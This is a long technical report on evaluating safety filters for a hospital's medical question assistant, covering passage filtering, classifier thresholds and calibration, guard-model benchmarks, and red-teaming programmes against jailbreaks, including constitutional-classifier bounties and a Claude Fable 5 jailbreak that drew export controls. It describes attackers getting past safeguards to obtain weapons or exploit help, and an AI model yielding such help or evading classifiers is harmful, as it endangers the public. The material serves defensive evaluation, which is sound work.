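Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had five open models filter retrieved passages by scoring each from 0 to 5 and answering from the best five. This was more accurate than using the first five passages in their original order in 13 of 15 combinations of model and test. On questions with conflicting web evidence, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 76.4%, while Mistral 7B's fell from 65.8% to 63.7%. The gain was largest when there was room for only a few passages. Llama gained 11.4 percentage points with room for three passages and 2.1 with room for ten, because almost all the passages fitted anyway.

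Scoring each passage three times, or adding further checks for consistency and conflict, did not reliably improve results. Small cross-encoders picked passages about as well as Mistral 7B, so the hospital would not need a large model to pick them.

Some passages are on topic but mislead because they are wrong. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) use a small classifier to detect sets of passages that contain both misleading text and the right answer, and leave the larger model to detect when the answer is missing. A missing answer calls for another search, but if an outdated leaflet contradicts the current one, somebody has to remove the old leaflet.

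Filtering too strictly discards useful text. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fixed similarity cutoff of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant snippets on average, while 0.60 kept only 43%. The team instead labels some snippets first, then chooses the cutoff that keeps a set share of the relevant ones. With a target of 95%, their embedding-based filter removed 22% of the text, and a score for the factual quality of answers rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.72.

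Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, found that such a careful cutoff can also achieve almost nothing. Their assistant answered 75 questions about old conversations from summaries, plus whichever original passages fitted in the prompt. A cutoff designed to keep 90% of the helpful passages changed the prompt for just one question, because the passages it rejected would rarely have fitted anyway. They then tried harsher filters:

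| Passages restored | Saving in input text | Correct answers out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| All that fit | 0% | 50 |
| Moderate cutoff | 26% | 52 |
| Strict cutoff | 49% | 39–40 |
| Best passage only | 60% | 35–38 |
| None | 82% | 23 |

The moderate cutoff's lead of two answers could easily be chance, since the team tried 60 settings on the same questions. The loss from the strict cutoff is much larger. The strict cutoff restored no passage for 21 of the 75 questions.

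Filtering out a needed passage could do more harm in the hospital than a wrong answer does in a test. The usual dose of ibuprofen and the warning for people with kidney disease may be in different passages of the same leaflet, and the warning may score lower because it doesn't mention the dose the patient asked about. The hospital should therefore rank the passages, keep as many as comfortably fit and drop only those with very low scores. It could also attach a medicine's warnings to every passage about that medicine, so that they are kept or dropped together.

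## Measuring accuracy and setting the threshold

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful questions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On the hospital's 100,000 questions a day, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful questions and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 90 / (90 + 999), or 8%. In general,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

where b is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false positive rate.

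Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the hospital's precision to 47%, and cutting it to 0.05% would raise it to 64%. Better recall helps much less. If the classifier caught 99% of harmful questions and still flagged 1% of harmless ones, precision would rise only from 8% to 9%.

Published tests rarely show this problem because they contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, compared language models and guard models on about 1,400 items from seven public test sets, roughly half of them harmful. The even split keeps a model from looking good by flagging everything, but it also makes precision look much better than it would be in use. ToxicChat is closer to real use, with about 7% of its test prompts toxic, according to Artificial Analysis. The table gives the precision of a classifier with 90% recall:

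| Base rate | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 7% (ToxicChat) | 87% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% (the hospital) | 8% | 47% | 64% |

F1 also depends on the base rate. With a false positive rate of 1%, this classifier would have an F1 of 94% on the balanced test and 15% at the hospital.

The hospital also has to measure its own base rate, and the estimate will be imprecise because harmful questions are rare. If pharmacists read 10,000 random questions and found 10 harmful ones, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision could therefore be from 31% to 62%.

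### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a question is harmful, C_fp the cost of flagging a harmless question and C_fn the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and letting the question through has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

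p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose the hospital decides that missing a harmful question is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. It should then flag any question with a probability of harm above 1/51, or about 2%. Most questions just above that threshold are harmless, but letting the few harmful ones through would be bad enough to justify refusing them all. If a miss were only 10 times as bad, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9%.

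The rule needs a calibrated score, meaning that about 2% of the questions with a score of 0.02 are harmful. A score calibrated on a balanced test will be far too high at the hospital. The operator can correct it by converting the score to odds and multiplying by the ratio of harmful to harmless questions in real traffic, which is 1 to 999 here. A score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1 on the balanced test, but 49 to 999 at the hospital, a probability of under 5%. By the same arithmetic, the 2% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.95 on the balanced test. The correction assumes that the hospital's harmful and harmless questions resemble those in the test, which is rarely quite true.

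Hu uses the same kind of costs to compare whole classifiers, adding up false alarms and weighted misses at a given base rate. When the two mistakes are equally bad and at most 5% of content is harmful, the cheapest of six general-purpose models is OLMo-2-7B, although it misses 54% of harmful items. The comparison leaves out the option of having no filter. The table below adds it, using the hospital's traffic and counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50:

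| Classifier | False positive rate | Share of harm missed | Daily cost at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 100% | 5,000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12,500 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 19,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 6,500 |
| Invented classifier | 1% | 10% | 1,500 |
| Invented classifier | 0.1% | 10% | 600 |

All three real models would do more harm than good at these rates. Their false positive rates on ordinary patients' questions would probably be much lower, because several of Hu's test sets contain harmless items chosen to look alarming. The hospital could also raise the models' thresholds. Still, a filter that performs fairly well on a balanced test can be worse than no filter where harmful content is rare.

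Artificial Analysis recommends that clinical tools favour recall and accept more false positives, since a single miss can be unacceptable. That advice suits a service where a false positive only takes up a reviewer's time. The hospital's assistant refuses flagged questions, so its threshold also has to account for the harm to patients whose questions are wrongly refused.

### How well calibrated guard models are

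Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting a classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence, then comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a guard is right on 85% of the 800 verdicts where its confidence averages 95%, and on 60% of the 200 where it averages 65%. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts, which is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points.

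Guard models tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for questions and 11.4% for answers. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

Newer guards are not clearly better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports average errors between 8.8% and 25.8% among 13 guards. The team's own model, which compares how likely the text would be if it were safe with how likely it would be if it were unsafe, had the lowest error. Llama Guard 3 came second at 9.5%, but its error ranged from 2.5% on one dataset to 26.6% on another, so an operator can't rely on a published average.

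A correction called temperature scaling often removes much of the overconfidence. The operator divides the classifier's logit by a constant T before applying the sigmoid. With T = 5, a logit of 4 becomes 0.8, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.69. Hu fitted a separate T for each of six general-purpose models on half the items and tested it on the other half. The fitted values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

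Temperature scaling does not make a classifier better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, because it does not change how the classifier ranks them. A classifier that gave every question at the hospital a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. OLMo-2-7B had a milder version of this problem. Before scaling, it had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking but missed the most harm.

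Scaling can do little to correct a classifier's scores when nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that gives only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, and scaling its scores reduced this to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false positive rate was limited to 1%.

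Thresholds can also fail on new kinds of text. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides only the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. The team chose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of cases in the development data. Without training for calibration, the guard decided only 34% to 42% of cases in three unfamiliar test sets.

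If the hospital has enough labelled questions, it can skip calibration and compare thresholds directly. In the earlier example, if a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, the narrow boundary's weighted errors total 100 + 20 × 50 = 1,100 and the wide boundary's total 1,100 + 5 × 50 = 1,350, so the hospital would choose the narrow one. Adding a deliberate safety margin means choosing the wide one because a miss would be much worse than that.

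### A ranking of fourteen guards

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, compares 14 openly available classifiers on 79,331 texts from four datasets. It ranks them by recall, the share of unsafe texts they catch, on the grounds that missing harm is riskier than a false alarm. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard came first with 84%. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of the unsafe texts, and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%.

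A classifier that flagged everything would top a ranking by recall, so the false positive rates matter. They follow from the paper's figures for precision and recall:

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen guard, 4B | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety, 8B | 77.3% | 31% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 73.8% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 24.9% | 7% |
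| Qwen guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% |

The false positive rates above for Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard agree with the accuracy figures in the paper's tables, but a chart in the paper implies higher rates.

The Qwen guard ranked first by flagging nearly half of the harmless texts. At the hospital, that rate would produce about 46,000 false alarms a day. The ranking also depended on the testers' choice to count the guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. When they counted it as safe, the guard fell to tenth place in recall. Even then, it caught almost twice as much as gpt-oss-safeguard at about the same false positive rate, so its lead over the two larger models on this benchmark doesn't come only from flagging more harmless texts.

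The benchmark may not measure safety. All the harmless texts and 73% of the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web snippets that no person labelled for this test. Harsh and colleagues called a snippet unsafe if Jigsaw's Perspective classifier scored it above 0.5, so the ranking largely measures agreement with an older classifier. When the team raised that labelling threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of unsafe texts in the benchmark fell from 91% to 24%. The Qwen guard's precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8%, although none of its verdicts had changed.

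Perspective's score was also an average over the opening of each snippet and its continuation. The paper lists testing only prompts as a limitation. If the guards received only the openings, they lacked part of the text used to determine each label.

The labels also don't match some guards' policies well. Llama Guard 4 uses the MLCommons hazard list, which has no category for swearing, and it caught 12% of the profanity but 81% of the violence. On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of requests for harmful help, it caught 92% and 93%. The Qwen guard caught all of the HarmBench requests but only 55% of those in StrongREJECT. These two sets made up only 257 of the 79,331 texts, so they hardly affected the ranking. However, a question-answering service has more reason to worry about such requests than about rude web pages.

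Llama Guard 4 had a middling result on a different group of benchmarks, where *RealGuard* (2026) reports that it caught 64% of harmful requests. A policy mismatch is a weaker explanation for gpt-oss-safeguard's misses, because Harsh and colleagues gave it a written policy for each of their categories and it still caught only 37% of the violent content. However, it did about as well as the much larger GPT-5 with reasoning in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, scoring 43.6% to GPT-5's 43.2%. That test applied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict under every policy was right.

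The paper also reports a correlation of 0.21 between guard size and recall. This is slightly positive and could easily be chance with 14 models, so it gives no reason to prefer either a small guard or a large one. The paper, however, describes the correlation as inverse and concludes that larger guards are not safer.

### Public prompts and new ones

A guard may do well on a public test because its training data included the same prompts or very similar ones. Young (2025) checked for this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* by testing ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

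Chance cannot explain a gap of 57 points. The standard error for 33.8% of 145 prompts is √(0.338 × 0.662 / 145), or 3.9 points, so the 95% interval is about 8 points either way, compared with under 2 points for the public prompts. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the new prompts come in groups with a similar style, and a guard that misses one prompt in a group will often miss the others.

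The two sets also have very different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that lets almost everything through will score much better on the public set. This difference explains all of Llama Guard 3 8B's apparent drop from 51.1% to 24.8%. Its overall results imply that it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones. The difference explains almost none of Qwen3Guard-8B's drop. By the same calculation, that model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

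Three explanations remain for Qwen3Guard:

- Contamination means that the guard trained on the test prompts themselves. Many of the public prompts had been online since 2022 or 2023, so this is possible, but Young acknowledges that the test cannot prove it.
- Overfitting means that the guard learned what public test prompts tend to look like without having seen these ones. The scores would look the same.
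- The new prompts may simply be harder. Most public prompts in the JailbreakBench collection state a harmful aim openly, while many of the new ones resemble ordinary requests from researchers or office staff.

Some direct evidence supports the third explanation. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench categories but 57% on a public collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice. The guards often missed these jailbreaks even though they were just as available for training.

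Some of the new prompts also have doubtful labels. One example asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. The guards' high rate of supposed misses in those categories shows that the test counted most such prompts as harmful. The hospital would want its assistant to answer the question about chemicals. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but their agreement doesn't show that the labels match each guard's policy.

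The gap therefore probably comes partly from overfitting or contamination and partly from harder prompts and stricter labels, in unknown proportions. A better test would reword the public prompts while keeping their meaning and difficulty. A large drop in performance on the reworded versions would suggest memorisation.

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *GuardNet* about a detector called protectai-v2. It had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a gap they attribute to memorisation. It is at least as likely that JailbreakBench tests a different task from the one the detector was built for. The 50 prompts included prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model follow instructions its operator did not give. JailbreakBench mostly contains plain requests without injected instructions,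 half of them harmful. A detector built only for injections should flag almost none of these, and protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

Choosing a favourable threshold can greatly inflate a detector's score on a small test, as the team's own detector shows. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 on the 50 prompts from 0.77 to 0.92. On JailbreakBench, its best F1 was 0.71, with a false positive rate of 53%. Flagging every prompt in that balanced set would have given an F1 of 0.67.

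Overlap between test and training data is easier to deal with when it is known. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) marks one NVIDIA guard's scores on the Aegis 2.0 test set as possibly affected by a leak. On questions from that set, the guard scored 0.87, just ahead of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at 0.86. On another set, where its score was not marked, it scored 0.68 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.76. An operator choosing between them should give the second comparison more weight.

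### How many test items are enough

A classifier that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless questions could still have a false positive rate of almost 6%. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n questions is (1 − F)ⁿ. To support a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, that chance must be below 5% when F is 0.001:

0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The hospital therefore needs to test the classifier on about 3,000 harmless questions without a false alarm. With one false alarm it would need about 4,750 questions, and with two about 6,300. After a test with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items tested.

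Even a good classifier will often fail a test that allows no errors. If its true false positive rate were 0.05%, it would have a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 3,000 questions. A larger test is fairer. In 20,000 questions, the same classifier would raise about 10 false alarms, which would put the upper limit on its estimated false positive rate at 0.085%.

To measure how often the classifier raises false alarms, the hospital can run it on 20,000 random questions from real traffic. Pharmacists need to read only the flagged questions, because every false alarm is among them. If 0.1% of questions should be flagged, they would read about 28 questions, of which about 18 would be correct flags and 10 would be false alarms.

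Recall is harder to measure because the classifier doesn't flag the harmful questions it misses. If it catches 90 of the day's 100 harmful questions, the other 10 are among nearly 99,000 unflagged questions. A random sample of 10,000 of those would contain about one miss. The pharmacists can find more by reading the questions that scored just below the threshold, but they learn little this way about harmful questions with very low scores.

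The hospital therefore also needs a separate set of harmful questions. If the classifier catches 90% of 100 such questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 points either way. With 400 questions, it is about 3 points. Splitting those 400 evenly into five categories leaves 80 in each, which widens the interval for a single category to nearly 7 points.

An average can hide poor results on small categories. *PolyGuard*, a set of policy-based tests unrelated to the guard model of the same name, compares 19 guards and finds that F1 differs widely between risk categories for many of them. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, only 173 of 79,331 texts are about suicide and self-harm, so a guard could miss all of them and lose less than half a percentage point of overall recall.

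### Languages, dialects and groups of users

A classifier can also have a low average error rate but work badly for some patients. Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients write in a second language, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their harmless questions but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.95%, which would meet a target of 1%, but those patients would account for more than half of the false alarms.

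The large comparisons above could not have found such a gap, because Harsh and colleagues, Young and Hu all tested only in English. Hu also notes that the results are not broken down by dialect or group. Some of Hu's figures nevertheless suggest that the subject of a sentence can affect groups differently. The ToxiGen test set contains hateful and harmless statements about groups of people. Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 61% of the harmless ones, compared with 27% of the harmless items in a set of offensive and ordinary dialogue. For Gemma-2-9B the figures were 33% and 7%. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B both handled ordinary mentions of identity poorly. One flagged text that a patient might easily write about their own life, and the other would have led a filter to block such text.

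*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that six guards all caught a larger share of attacks in a Russian test set than in an English one. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, for example, caught 91% in Russian and 83% in English. The guards are unlikely to understand Russian better than English, so the Russian attacks were probably easier. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the guards handle each language. A fair comparison needs the same questions in both languages, with a native speaker checking that the translation has kept the meaning.

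Translation can miss local slang, insults and names for medicines, as well as the way many people mix languages within a sentence. The usual remedy is local data. GovTech, the Singapore agency behind the off-topic filter, built LionGuard 2 for the country's mix of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It is a small classifier that uses ready-made multilingual embeddings, so the agency could adapt it with local examples without training a large language model. The hospital could do something similar if its main classifier proved weak in a language that many patients use.

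Measuring each language separately also takes time. If 200 patients a day write in Polish, the hospital will need about 15 days to collect the 3,000 harmless questions that could show that the false positive rate for Polish is below 0.1%.

### A test plan for the hospital

The hospital can put these pieces together in a plan that a few pharmacists could carry out:

1. Collect three separate sets: at least 400 harmful questions, 20,000 random questions from real traffic, and about 300 borderline ones such as the question about tablets in yoghurt. Report recall on the first, false alarms on the second and agreement with the policy's rulings on the third. A single score for all three would mostly reflect how many borderline questions the testers had included.
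2. Write new harmful and borderline questions instead of copying them from public tests, and keep them private. Use one half to choose the threshold and the other half only for the final measurement.
3. Count outputs that are not verdicts. Young found that two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 11% and 14% of cases. The software has to treat such an output as either a flag or a pass, and that choice affects the results.
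4. Report results for each category of harm and each language, with the number of questions beside every percentage.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the policy, the classifier, its prompt or the answering model, and add questions from new complaints and newly discovered misses.

The last step matters even for changes that look trivial. In Young's test, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% across seven prompt templates, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one point. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the harmful items in a set of moral judgements to missing 2%, and from wrongly flagging 3% of the harmless ones to flagging 73%. Testing with a fixed set of questions can reveal a change like that in an afternoon, but it can't show how well the filter would work against people who keep trying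 to get past it.

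## Testing the filter against deliberate evasion

Suppose the hospital's filter catches 90% of the 400 harmful questions in its test set. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the question and try again, and a fixed test set does not include those further tries. If every new wording had an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one of ten tries would succeed 65% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because one person's rewordings tend to resemble each other, or higher, because each refusal hints at what the filter blocks. Anyone who finds a wording that works can also post it online.

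Published success rates for single attempts understate the chance that someone who keeps trying will succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical weapons. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have a 51% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once, and a 95% chance of getting past Gemini's. Gray Swan keeps its questions private and collects its attacks from public competitions, so the attacks come from people trying to win.

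MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark measures how much worse a system does under attack than on ordinary harmful questions, a difference called the resilience gap. This is more informative than a test without attacks, but the benchmark uses a set of known techniques. A developer could train a filter to block those without making it much harder to beat with a new one. An operator needs people to attack the filter to find out how well it works against those who adapt.

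### How a red-teaming programme works

Red-teaming means hiring or inviting people to try to defeat a safeguard so the operator can measure and fix its weaknesses. The operator first writes the target questions. Anthropic has used eight or ten at a time, all on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and asked participants for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across the questions. Building a weapon takes many steps, so an approach that gets one answer is much less useful to an attacker than one that gets them all.

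The operator then sets a reward. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in its first programme. The reward has to be large enough to persuade skilled people to spend weeks on a task that will probably earn them nothing. If it is too small, the filter may go unbroken only because the best attackers chose better-paid work.

Grading the answers is hard because an answer can look alarming and contain nothing useful. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compare each answer with one from a model that has no safeguards. A language model writes a list of criteria for each target question, and further runs of a language model count how many of them an answer meets. An answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer. If the unguarded answer meets 24, for example, the attacker's must meet at least 12. This threshold is arbitrary,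 since an answer that meets 11 might include the most difficult step.

Automated graders also make mistakes. In a public challenge in 2025, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if it had rerun the grader. A panel of graders can reduce such errors. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful aims. Five language models judged every apparent success, and at least four had to agree before it counted.

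The operator also has to define success before testing starts. Cunningham and colleagues record a high-risk vulnerability when one attack gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. Anthropic's first programme counted only attacks that got detailed answers to every question. An attack that worked on six of eight questions would therefore be a high-risk vulnerability under the first definition but wouldn't count under the second. Without an agreed definition, the operator and the testers can keep disagreeing about whether an attack succeeded. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a researcher who publicly claimed to have broken the model's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed its classifiers.

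The hospital could run a small version of such a programme. Its pharmacists would write eight target questions about poisoning and criteria for grading the answers, because the hospital rents its answering model and has no unguarded copy to compare them with. Three outside testers could each have a week, with a bonus for any approach that works on at least six questions. The hospital should log every attempt and the hours spent, including those of testers who find nothing, since it cannot calculate a rate without them.

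### The 2025 study and the public challenge

In Anthropic's first programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by a prototype of the company's constitutional classifiers. Nobody found a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten test questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power for everyday use.

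Anthropic built an updated version of its classifiers and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get around classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

The study's results therefore describe two different systems. The 183 people failed to break the prototype, while the increase in refusals of only 0.38 percentage points was measured on the updated version, which was tested against a fixed set of prompts. Of those 10,000 prompts, 440 (4.4%) succeeded.

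The public challenge, held from February 3 to 10, 2025, gave people another chance to attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats with the system. All of them got past the first question. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two.

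Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It considered a second borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer and change the approach considerably for some other questions. The other two got answers to every question, but without an approach general enough to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is compatible with finding none in 3,000. By the rule for tests with no errors, the second result only shows that the rate is probably below about one per 1,000 hours.

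Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally update them and investigate users who repeatedly set them off. Both points are fair, but a real attacker also has more than a week and no reason to report a success.

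### How certain the 2026 ranking is

Cunningham and colleagues used the same basic method to test the four systems whose costs the report compared earlier. The last two columns below give the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts, with a 95% interval calculated from the published counts:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
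| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe first, then probe and separate classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If testers should find μ vulnerabilities on average, the chance that they find exactly k is

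P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

Testers found one vulnerability in the final system. The upper limit is the value of μ at which finding one or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

e^(−μ) (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57

Dividing 5.57 by 0.198 million attempts gives an upper limit of 28.1 per million. For the lower limit, we use the expected count μ that would give a 2.5% chance of finding one or more. This is about 0.025, or 0.1 per million attempts.

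All four intervals include a rate of 12 per million, so the four systems could be equally hard to break. If the oldest and newest systems were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time. Testers would have had to reach about 560,000 attempts without a second finding to separate their intervals.

Although the intervals overlap, there is moderate evidence that exchange classifiers improved on the older pair. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 8.1 per million, less than half the rate of the oldest. If all four systems were equally strong, the oldest would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities less than 5% of the time. There is hardly any evidence for a ranking among the three newer systems.

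These intervals understate the uncertainty because attempts are not independent. One person may send hundreds of variations on an idea, and several findings may come from the same idea. The team also changed the rewards and the questions before testing the cascade, and the systems did not all protect the same Claude model.

Four attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours. No participant managed this against the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, the cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

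Such experts may matter more than the average participant, and their tools are improving. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a strong new attack method in February 2026. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A price is easier to use than a rate per million attempts, because an operator can compare it with what an attacker would gain. The price will fall as attack tools improve,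 so it needs regular updating.

### Answers that evasion makes worse

Hiding a harmful request from a classifier often makes it harder for the model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two attacks that had got past the older classifiers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

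Guessing would get about 25% right, and Claude normally scores 49.2 points above that. One attack cut this lead to 24 points, about half, and the other cut it to 7.3 points, about 15% of the original. An attacker who used the second attack to get instructions for making a weapon would probably receive many wrong steps and have trouble identifying them.

This protection is only partial because the damage varies widely. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find approaches that preserve more of the model's ability. A stronger answering model can also remain dangerous after losing some of its ability, and an expert may be able to correct its errors. Grading against an unguarded model accounts for the damage, since a badly garbled answer will not reach half the unguarded model's score.

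The hospital should expect even less protection, because a poisoner may need only the name of a medicine and an amount. Producing these takes little reasoning, and the retrieved leaflet may contain both.

### Fable 5 and the export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. The US government then learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

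On June 12 the government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, this was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

CNAS reports that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Officials said the jailbreak report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak, supported only by "verbal evidence".

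The government had good reason to worry, because within three days someone had found a way around the safeguards meant to keep the underlying model's exceptional hacking ability from the public. Officials could not yet know how much further the technique would go. Losing Fable 5 for a few weeks would inconvenience its users, but an attack on a power grid could kill people. However, the order took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to defend computer systems.

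Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It found that weaker models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models Anthropic tested on the single exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report would have given an attacker little that was new. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because someone else might have used it to look for flaws that were harder to find. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in concluding that the technique was minor, because two of its products were offline.

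Anthropic has not said how many more harmless coding requests its new classifier flags, so outsiders cannot judge whether the better blocking justifies the extra false alarms. The classifier blocks one known technique over 99% of the time, but a variation might get through more often. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

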